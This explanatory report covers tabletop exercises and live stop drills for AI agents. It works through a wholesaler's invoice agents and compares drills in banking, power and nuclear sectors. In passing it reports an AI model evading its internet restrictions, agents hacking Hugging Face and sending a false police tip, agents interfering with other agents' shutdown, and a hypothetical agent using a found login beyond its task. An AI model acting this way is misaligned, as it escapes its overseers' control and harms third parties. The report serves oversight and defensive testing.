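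A second exercise the same year added companies that use AI in critical infrastructure. It also tested a draft playbook based on the first exercise, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The finished playbook appeared on 14 January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says the playbook guides AI providers, developers and adopters in voluntarily sharing AI-related cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners, and sets out what CISA may do with that information.

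Testing a draft on the people who will have to use it is a good idea that other organisers could copy. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* credits the second exercise with making the playbook practical. But Cisco took part, and CISA's announcements describe the aims and the players but not the players' mistakes. Other firms can therefore use the playbook and the published scenarios, but they can't learn from those mistakes. CISA also designed both exercises around cyber incidents. In the wholesaler's case, however, nobody has attacked the AI system, and the firm that has to call for help is also the one whose agents did the damage.

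Players in In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play respond to an AI system that has failed without an attacker. A data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while people are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). The tool only gives a verdict, so there is no agent to stop. The plot is well chosen, because In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the share may be different now.

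Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan covers what to do with the system in the meantime. Under the wholesaler's plan, the clerk would respond to the Friday inject by paying the most urgent invoices by hand, and everyone would know how many she can manage in a day.

The research institute RAND has run a series of games called "Day After AGI", about crises involving very advanced AI. Its report *Infinite Potential* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, China exploits anger about AI and lost jobs through a coordinated influence campaign, which escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players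 struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, and found that state officials might face the attacks first without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND's recommendations include structured playbooks for incident response.

Loss of control over AI was not the threat in these seven games, so they offer little evidence about how to stop an agent. Their method is more useful. RAND ran the same scenario seven times, and its notetakers used a standard template, which helps to separate one group's mistake from a problem that most groups run into. A firm that holds a single tabletop can't make that distinction. However, law students may not make the same decisions as real security advisers.

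In October 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware, which relays the report, the scenarios include an AI out of human control that damages banking, telecommunications or utilities such as power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. The exercises reportedly also cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, presents the exercises as preparation for a political revolt against the companies' products, which goes well beyond what the spokesperson said. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Wilkins gives dates, participants or findings, so we can't tell whether anyone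 rehearsed shutting down an agent.

| Exercise | Players | Scenario | Did agents act on their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's first, 2024 | Over 50 experts from industry and government | Cyber incident involving an AI system | No, by CISA's description |
| CISA's second, 2024 | AI companies and critical-infrastructure firms | Cyber incident involving an AI system | No, by CISA's description |
| In-Q-Tel's role-play | — | Bias in a deepfake detector | No, and nobody attacked the detector |
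| RAND's seven games, 2025–26 | Former officials, academics, law students, RAND staff | Influence campaign, then attacks on AI infrastructure | No |
| AI companies, reported October 2026 | Company teams and leaders | Disaster caused by AI, in critical infrastructure | Yes, reportedly |

Of the exercises covered here, those about AI acting on its own have the least public detail. There seem to be no public reports yet of a tabletop based on the October practices, which is unsurprising because only a few weeks have passed.

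### Choosing the scenario from test results

A firm that has tested its agents can get better scenarios from its test results than from the news, where companies often find them. Suppose 3,000 independent evaluation runs of the invoice agent gave the results below. The last two columns apply them to the wholesaler's 2,000 invoices a month.

| Failure | Runs out of 3,000 | Cases a month | Has the firm dealt with it before? |
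|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | 90 | About 60 | Almost daily |
| Entered a system outside its task | 12 | About 8 | Never |
| Paid an unregistered account | 0 | Up to 2 | Never |

Wrong totals are the most common failure, but the worst choice for an exercise because the clerk already gets plenty of practice with them. The second row is the best choice because eight cases a month are too many to ignore, each could affect another company, and nobody at the firm has handled one. The third row should come next. The agent had no failures of this kind in 3,000 test runs, but the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

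The planners can also base the scenario on the 12 failed runs. The trajectories record what the agent did and in what order, so the planners don't have to guess, and a sceptical player can read them. An exercise that always starts with an alert trains people only for incidents their monitoring already catches, so if the firm's monitoring caught only seven of the 12, the exercise should open with a phone call from outside, as the invented one does.

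The after-action report can then supply new tests. In the worked example, a player might ask whether the agents would use a login found in an unrelated email, and find that nobody knows. To test this, the testers write an invoice with no delivery note and put an old email with a working login in the mailbox. They build a copy of the supplier's portal that contains other customers' documents, and give the agent the permissions it has in deployment. The agent fails if it signs in with a credential that nobody issued to it. It passes if it writes to the supplier or flags the invoice for the clerk.

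Suppose the agent fails in 9 of 300 runs, or 3%, each with a different invoice. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%. At the 3% rate, if 50 invoices a month arrive without a delivery note, the agent would break into a supplier's portal once or twice a month. The wholesaler can show the developer this result and repeat the test after every update. It should also keep some variants of the invoice secret.

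Many findings from an exercise shouldn't become tests of the agent. For example, if nobody knew the developer's emergency number, the firm needs a list of phone numbers, and if nobody knew whether the pause button works, someone should press it to find out.

Tabletop exercises based only on evaluation results can miss the same failures as the evaluations, which cover only what their designers thought of. The best remedy is to draw on real incidents. A firm could base every third exercise on an incident at another company, regardless of its own test results.

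### What talking cannot reveal

When a player in a tabletop exercise says "I would revoke the credential", the facilitator accepts the answer. Nobody learns whether she still has administrator rights, whether the bank's website lets her do it before office hours, or how long it would take. Players also tend to describe the plan as written. They may believe they would stop the agents at once, but hesitate on a real morning with 230 invoices waiting and a manager who wants them paid.

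Discussing a scenario reveals even less about the agents. In a ransomware tabletop, an experienced facilitator can improvise as the attacker because people know a fair amount about how ransomware gangs behave. Far fewer people can predict what forty instances of a model will do when half their tools stop working. In a discussion, the agents do whatever the planners wrote, but real agents might stop, or they might find the login in the shared note and carry on.

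## Live drills on running agents

In a live drill, somebody stops the running agents. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A live drill beforehand would probably have revealed both the failure to stop automatically and the confusion.

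Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends giving agents no access until they pass. It also recommends drilling agents as a team, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did things together that testing a single agent could miss.

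### A drill on a copy of the system

Suppose the wholesaler sets up a copy of its invoice system, in which forty agents work through last month's invoices and pay them through a simulated bank. The staff and the alerts are real. An agent may not misbehave during the drill, so the organisers plant a harmless marker event that looks like misbehaviour. One of them uses an agent's credential to send one cent to an account outside the supplier register. The staff know only that there will be a drill this week.

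| Time | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An organiser sends the one-cent payment | The clock starts |
| 10:18 | The clerk notices the unfamiliar account | Time to detect: 18 minutes |
| 10:25 | The duty manager orders a stop | Time to decide: 7 minutes |
| 10:29 | The IT lead sends the stop command; 28 agents stop and 12 carry on | Sessions still active after the stop: 12 |
| 10:33 | She revokes the bank credential, but the payment tool checked permissions only at start-up, so the 12 keep paying | — |
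| 10:41 | She restarts the payment tool and the last agent stops | Time to stop: 16 minutes from the order |
| 10:50 | The clerk starts paying urgent invoices by hand | Time to fallback: 9 minutes from the last agent's stop |
| 11:05 | A test contact at the bank confirms that she has received the warning | Time to notify: 47 minutes from detection |
| 14:10 | The agents restart from a verified configuration | Time to restore: 3 hours 29 minutes from the last agent's stop |

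The wholesaler should define these measures before the drill. If the time to stop were measured only up to the stop command, it would be 4 minutes, and nobody would have a reason to look for the other twelve agents. The bank's test contact has to know about the drill, or she might freeze the firm's real accounts.

The organisers should also check an hour or two later that the system is still in its restored state. In an ordinary outage at OpenAI, engineers restored service by undoing a faulty configuration change, but an automated deployment then reapplied it and caused a second disruption. At the wholesaler, a nightly script could similarly restore a permission that the IT lead had removed from the agents.

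The table has no row for false stops, where staff or a monitor stops an agent that has done nothing wrong. To measure them, the organisers can also plant harmless oddities, such as a genuine supplier with a new, properly approved account. They should report false stops next to the time to detect, because a firm can detect everything quickly by stopping its agents whenever anything looks unusual. OpenAI has made false stops less disruptive for its long-running agents. Its monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Users may get into the habit of clicking "continue", though.

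### How much the agents do before they stop

A simple formula turns these times into an estimate of exposure:

actions taken = instances × actions per minute × (minutes to detect + decide + stop)

If each of the forty agents made a payment every two minutes for all 41 minutes of the drill, they would make 40 × 0.5 × 41 = 820 payments. The exact number is 652, because 28 of the agents stopped twelve minutes before the last one. If the clerk had noticed the marker after 5 minutes instead of 18, the agents would have made 260 fewer payments. A stop command that worked instantly on all forty would have prevented only 152. The wholesaler should therefore improve detection before fixing the stop command.

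The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 2.7 a minute across all instances combined. At that rate, agents would take about 400 actions in two and a half hours, the time OpenAI needed to stop its run in September.

OpenAI has since built a faster stop, called Control Room, which it says takes at most 35 seconds. The company also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. If the alert took the full 30 minutes and someone then took ten minutes to decide to stop the agents, agents working at the Hugging Face rate would take about 110 actions before they stopped, fewer than two of them during the final 35 seconds. OpenAI could therefore gain little by making the stop faster unless it also shortened the time to alert and decide.

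The formula uses an average rate, but the rate was presumably higher at the height of the attack, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places between 11 and 13 July. It also treats all actions as equal, though stealing one administrator credential can matter more than the next thousand actions. Stopping an agent quickly also can't make up for a very long delay in detection. TechRadar reports that a false murder tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

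### Stopping agents without their cooperation

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, stops a research job by cutting off its access to the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an ID, and that whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Control Room refuses once someone has terminated the job. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often. It can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly reuses recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

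If Control Room fails, the system denies every request. This is the safer default, but a fault in Control Room can stop all the research at once. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the rule covered research on frontier models at launch and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system.

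The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts led to a stop. It adds that the underlying process may keep running even though the model produces no further output. A drill should therefore check what the process does after the stop.

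Outside checks on emergency shutdowns may become a requirement. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, California's governor ordered recommendations on 18 September on such shutdowns for the most advanced models, and his order says that someone independent should regularly verify that the shutdowns work. Regular drills in front of an outside observer would be an obvious way to do this.

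### From a small part of the live system to all of it

A first drill is best run on a copy of the live system, where mistakes do little harm. But a copy never matches the live system completely, so Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, argue for experiments on the live system even where a full copy exists. They worked at Netflix, which has deliberately broken parts of its own service for years.

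Netflix created a program called Chaos Monkey in 2010, according to InfoQ (2025). It shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service, but only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Once a month, Netflix also simulated the loss of an Amazon data-centre region by sending that region's customers elsewhere. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues report that all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a server. They give no figures on outages, so it is hard to say how much the practice improved reliability.

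A later Netflix system limits each experiment to a small group of users. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. The system makes this service fail for 1% of users, leaves it working for another 1%, and compares how many people in each group manage to start a video. If the service is as unimportant as its engineers believe, the two numbers should be about the same.

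Netflix's safety rules are worth copying. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. They run on weekdays from nine to five, and never while Netflix is moving customers out of a region because of a real problem. An experiment stops automatically if too many customers have trouble. Netflix's main monitoring data were about five minutes old, too old for this purpose, so the engineers used a separate feed that updated every second. One faulty device repeating the same error could still look like a widespread problem, so they had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid false stops. This presumably also made the system slower to react to real trouble.

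The experiments uncovered several badly set time limits and some services that were more important than their owners had thought. In one test, the rest of the system coped well when a service returned errors. In a later real incident, the service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure the test had not covered. A drill at the wholesaler could mislead in the same way if it tested only a revoked credential and the real problem was a control panel that wouldn't load.

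The wholesaler could limit its own live drill to two of its forty agents and to small invoices. It couldn't compare two groups as Netflix does, because 5% of its invoices is only about five a day, but the clerk could check every one of those by hand.

### Unannounced drills at Google

In an unannounced drill, responders don't know that it is coming. Google has run such drills on a large scale through its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, which its reliability engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes DiRT as an annual company-wide event in which hundreds of staff spend several days causing failures and dealing with them. In the most recent event at that time, they took down several groups of data-centre machines and some offices without notice. Google also barred key experts and leaders from helping, to test whether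 others could manage without them.

In one scenario, an earthquake cut off the company's headquarters in Mountain View. Some teams had moved their services from the affected data centre to their own workstations, then lost them when the organisers disconnected the campus. Alerts should have gone to other offices, but the outage also affected the system for redirecting them. The backup approval system started correctly but was useless, because everyone who could approve anything or appoint replacements was at headquarters. The wholesaler would have the same problem if only the finance director could authorise a stop or delegate that power.

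The emergency communications plan did even worse. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the conference on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else.

DiRT has also caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue. To limit the damage, specialists from different teams review each test, which must include a plan for undoing it. A command centre follows all the tests and can reverse any of them. Google exempts services that it already knows would fail, because nobody would learn anything new from the outage. If the wholesaler knows that revoking the agents' credential also stops payroll, it should likewise fix that before a live drill.

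The wholesaler's unannounced drill would need three rules:

- **Scope:** the organisers write down which agents, accounts and payments the drill may affect, and avoid busy days such as the end of the month.
- **Abort signal:** anyone involved can end the drill with an agreed phrase, and another phrase means that a real emergency has begun.
- **Informed observers:** one person each at the wholesaler, the bank and the vendor knows about the drill and can reverse it.

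Starting with unannounced drills would be a mistake. Google's first exercises caused no disruption, and their overall disaster scenario was hypothetical. Some of the tests weren't very useful, but they got teams to take part.

### Research that injects faults into agents

Researchers have begun to test agents in a similar way, through fault injection. They deliberately cause an error, such as a tool that doesn't respond, and watch what the agent does. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposed simulating failed agents and delayed messages, and described the approach as largely unexplored for groups of agents. *ReliabilityBench* (early 2026) introduced a test with adjustable faults that imitate those of live systems. Of the six earlier benchmarks it lists for comparison, only one injected faults, and only partially.

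*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) models its faults on incidents collected from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program placed between an agent and its tools reproduces similar faults in the same proportions. A tool may return wrong content, answer late or use the wrong format, and the fault may be permanent, temporary or intermittent. The agent needs no changes, so a deployer could use such a program on a finished product. The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", so buyers have reason not to assume that a larger model will cope better.

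How an error reaches an agent also affects how the agent responds, as the title of *Same Error, Different Recovery: How Delivery Changes LLM Agent Behavior* (2026) indicates. An agent with a revoked credential might receive a clear refusal, an empty reply or no reply. The wholesaler should test all three on the copy, because its agents might stop after a refusal but keep retrying when they get no reply.

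Retries are one reason restoring the system is hard. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as when a bank ignores a second payment with the same reference. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) makes the point in its title that this protection isn't enough. Even if the bank never pays twice, someone has to find out which payments went through before the agents stopped, and which suppliers received emails about payments that didn't go through.

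Other tools inject faults between agents or into the model's replies. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies corrupted communication between agents, including failures that nobody notices. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a handover between agents, and it labels the delay in the run's log. A drill needs such labels too, or an investigator may mistake a staged fault for a real one.

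In the study closest to a stand-down drill, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models to see whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Financial Express reports that they found interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The rates don't carry over to the wholesaler's agents because the tests took place in controlled environments, but they are still a good reason to stop all forty agents in a drill rather than just one.

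All this research tests the agents, but it doesn't measure how long a clerk takes to notice a strange payment or a manager takes to decide what to do. Those two delays were the longest in most of the real incidents of 2026.

### What a drill can break or miss

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) describes Amazon Web Services customers who improvised during an incident and caused more harm than the attacker had. Some stopped an agent halfway through a task and corrupted data that other systems relied on. Saul, who leads the company's incident-response team for customers, gives no figures. He recommends working out beforehand how each part of an AI system could be stopped, what each option would cost the business, and who may accept that cost. A drill on a copy of the system can test those estimates.

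Stopping the agents may also fail to cancel work they have already handed to another service, such as a scheduled payment, so the drill should continue until someone has asked the bank for a list of pending payments. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

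Agents may behave differently in a drill than in a real incident, as they sometimes do in tests. There seems to be no public research on this. The best precaution is to rely on controls that work whatever the agent does, and to measure the result at the bank. Running the drill on live invoices rather than a copy also gives the agent fewer signs that anything is unusual.

One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop will work next time. Even after ten successes in ten independent drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The wholesaler can't run full drills often enough to lower that limit much, but it could automatically stop and restart two agents every night. A year without a failure would bring the limit below 1%, if the system stayed the same. These nightly tests would cover only the technical stop, so the people would still need their own drills.

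The person who orders the stop may also lack the authority to do so. *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, not technical, according to Financial Express. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide to stop an agent that is part of a purchased product. The wholesaler can test this in a drill by having its duty manager ring the vendor's support desk and ask it to stop the agents. If the desk refuses to act without a director's signature, the wholesaler needs to change its contract.

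## Exercises and live tests in banking, electricity and nuclear power

The wholesaler decides whether to hold a drill, how hard to make it and whom to tell the result. British banks and American nuclear plants have much less choice, because their regulators order and observe the tests. American power companies choose whether to join their industry's exercise, and hundreds do. The organisers of these exercises have had to settle questions that agent drills will also raise, such as whether to warn the people being tested and what should happen to those who do badly.

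### Covert attacks on British banks

CBEST is a programme in which hired specialists attack a financial firm's live systems while its security staff go about their normal work. The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators run it for banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that operate markets and payment systems. It reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*.

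To begin a test, regulators choose a firm whose failure could hurt the wider financial system and agree with it which services the test should threaten, such as sending customers' payments. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test. A threat-intelligence company studies the firm as an attacker would and writes plausible, severe scenarios for attacking those services. Penetration testers then carry out the scenarios. They may break in and move from system to system, but they stop short of real damage, and the control group can halt them. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders review the attack together to see which steps raised an alert and which nobody noticed. The firm then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors follow up on it.

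Suppose the testers find a job advertisement that names a bank's payment software. One of them rings the helpdesk, pretends to be a new employee on the payments team and gets a password reset. She finds a spreadsheet of passwords on a shared drive, and one of them opens the payment system. She takes a screenshot to prove she could have sent money, and stops there. At the review, the bank learns that its monitoring recorded her login from an unusual machine but sent no alert.

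The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises the weaknesses found in 13 assessments. Testers found unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and open file shares, and accounts with far more access than they needed. Monitoring was often too poorly tuned to catch an attack early. Some firms did not properly separate their software development systems from those that run the business, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment.

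The same problems keep coming back. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) reported that the findings "again" showed the importance of basic cyber hygiene. The tests may do little to improve the sector, but it could also be that different firms take the test each year, or that testers, like real attackers, use the easiest way in. The published summaries don't show which explanation is right, because they don't name firms or give the number of firms with each weakness. The Bank's own explanation is that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, as when a firm changes an exposed password but still has no list of who can access what. It wants firms to check that each fix works and reduces the risk, instead of only recording that they made it.

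The 2025 summary also shows the limits of self-assessment. Firms rated how well they gather and use threat intelligence, and their average scores exceeded their own targets in every area. This doesn't contradict the poor monitoring that the testers found, because threat intelligence and detection are different skills. But a regulator with only the self-assessments would have had a much more positive view of the firms' security.

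CBEST also covers few firms, with only thirteen assessments a year, although in 2024 the regulators introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms. A firm that hires the same testers every time may face the same kind of attack, so the regulators now ask firms that keep the same provider to explain why.

The recurring findings matter for AI agents because an agent looking for another way to finish its task can find the same spreadsheet of passwords. The most common CBEST scenarios in 2025 involved a compromised supplier, social engineering or a malicious insider. An agent that is hosted by a vendor and handles a bank's payments combines the supplier and insider risks, since it comes from outside and has an insider's access. Testers could examine such an agent within the existing programme, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice and recording whether the bank's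 staff notice what the agent does next.

### The European version

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Countries could choose whether to adopt it, and in many of them banks took part voluntarily. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for financial firms selected by national authorities. These firms must take one at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval, and the test must cover critical functions on live systems. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA.

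The phases are much the same as in CBEST, but the rules are more specific. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, which gives the testers time to move slowly enough to avoid detection. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the test still reaches the inner defences. The attackers and defenders must then work through the attack together, which is known as purple teaming. A firm may use its own staff as attackers under certain conditions, but every third test must use outsiders, and the largest banks must always use them. The authority then issues an attestation, so that regulators in other EU countries can accept the test instead of ordering their own.

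DORA also allows a test to include an outside technology company if a critical function depends on it, and several financial firms can share one pooled test of that company. Pooled tests would suit AI developers. If fifty banks rent the same model for their payment agents, the developer could face fifty separate test attacks on its live systems, mostly revealing the same flaws. A single pooled test could replace them and inform all fifty banks of the flaws it found.

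The 12-week attack is harder to apply to agents. A developer that updates its model every month would change it two or three times during the attack, so the testers would have to record which version they faced at each step. As with CBEST, the final results go to the firm and the authorities, and the public doesn't learn how any particular bank did.

### Rehearsing a shutdown of the whole sector

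The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the financial authorities work with industry, develops simulations called SIMEX. They test whether dozens of banks and several authorities can work together, which a test of a single bank can't show. The scenario in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) was an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole UK financial sector would have to shut down and restart. In October 2026 the group rehearsed for a disruption at a global cloud provider.

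The players in such a simulation know about it in advance and don't attack anything. They practise decisions that no bank can make alone, such as which payments to restart first. The simulation has no pass mark, and the participating organisations help write the lessons.

There is some evidence that participants act on those lessons. According to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019), the exercise of 9 November 2018 showed that participants had implemented the recommendations from the previous one. They also practised using the executive group through which the authorities deal with the sector in a crisis. However, the Bank published its high-level findings only on 30 September 2019, almost eleven months later. If an exercise revealed a weakness in how firms stop a widely used agent, the developer might have released several new models before anyone who hadn't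 taken part could read about it.

### Whether Britain has acted on the call for AI stress tests

On 20 January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to start AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the aim was to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Neither authority ran any AI-specific cyber or market test at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

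The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the committee's charge of "wait and see" but agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, and that an industry taskforce had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse. She did not think financial firms were yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, though she expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly.

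The plans became firmer in November. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. It scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

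The committee's main concern, a market shock, has had a weaker response. The Bank also runs system-wide scenarios, which examine how banks, investors and asset managers affect one another in a crisis. The current one, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is a financial shock rather than a failure of AI systems. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next scenario, and another who said nobody had decided yet.

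Ten months after the call, the authorities have scheduled operational tests but have not publicly committed to a market test. As of late November, none of the planned AI exercises had taken place. Descriptions of the 2027 test also emphasise sophisticated cyber attacks, so it may not cover failures of a bank's own agents. There would be good reason to include such failures, since the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November says that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

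UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that the AI scenarios the Bank is considering emphasise disruption at many firms at once and little time to respond. A faulty model update could cause this kind of disruption among AI agents. For example, payment agents at six banks might begin to split large transfers on the same morning, and each bank might at first assume that the problem is its own.

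### GridEx

GridEx is the largest exercise in North America on attacks against the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has held it every two years since 2011 through its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. Taking part is voluntary.

The exercise has two parts. In the two-day distributed play, staff at each organisation respond from their own workplaces to a shared scenario that local planners have adapted to their company. They might call the neighbouring utility or decide which substation to repair first, but nobody switches off any real power lines. In the executive tabletop, senior people from industry and government discuss problems that no power company can solve alone, such as how to keep paying for electricity when the energy markets stop working.

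This split would suit exercises involving AI agents. In the distributed play, the wholesaler, its vendor and its bank could each respond from their own desks, so the vendor's real support staff could take part instead of someone playing their role. Executives and officials could meanwhile discuss whether to withdraw a faulty model that thousands of firms rely on, and how long those firms could manage without it.

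The latest round, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, followed by the tabletop on 20 November. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities. More than 500 organisations had joined in 2019, and RTO Insider's *GridEx* reports that the number fell in each of the next two rounds, so the 2025 increase was partly a recovery. In 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*.

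SecurityWeek (2025) attributes the recovery partly to new ways of taking part that made the exercise more accessible, and cites a 70% rise among small and medium-sized participants. Organisers of agent exercises should probably offer an easy version from the start, because most deployers will be closer in size to the wholesaler than to a large utility. The number of participants doesn't measure how well they responded, and it counts a utility that joins for an afternoon the same as one that mobilises its control room for two days.

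The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that NERC released its report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, with separate recommendations from the distributed play and the tabletop. Follow-up is best documented for the previous round, whose 2023 tabletop led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links open, running the system through long disruptions of the energy markets, and coordination between industry and the federal government. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reported that the tabletop's participants met again in late March to agree on the recommendations and that some companies had begun to carry them out. The E-ISAC was preparing an action plan for the rest.

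Bringing the same executives back about four months later is a good idea because they can approve the spending. But the E-ISAC can't force a utility to act on a recommendation, and companies' own accounts of their progress are weak evidence. Repeating part of the old scenario in the next round to see whether the same problem appears would be stricter.

The published summaries of GridEx VIII don't mention an AI agent. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats as parts of the scenario.

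### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Every three years, the guards at each US nuclear power plant have to defend it against a mock attack by armed intruders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a force-on-force inspection. Inspectors measure the guards against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. The exact description is secret. Because it limits the attack that a plant must be able to defeat, the guards and the inspectors can agree in principle on what counts as an adequate defense.

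The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes a two-phase security exercise. In the first phase, inspectors walk around the site, study the guards' positions and run tabletop drills on a model of the plant. They then write plans to attack possible weaknesses, with help from US special-operations troops. In the second, a mock adversary force carries out the plans with simulated weapons and explosives. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second guard force protects the plant from real attackers during the exercise.

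In 2025 the NRC held 18 inspections, one of them at a fuel facility that handles highly enriched uranium. Each should have included two exercises.

| Result | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their approved strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out their strategy effectively | 2 |
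| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather (2) or the government shutdown (1) | 3 |

The guards therefore succeeded in 30 of the 33 completed exercises, or 91%. Eight exercises from 2018 to 2025 were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. An older count in POWER's *security force* gives one failure in 23 exercises in 2014. These numbers are too small to show whether plants have improved.

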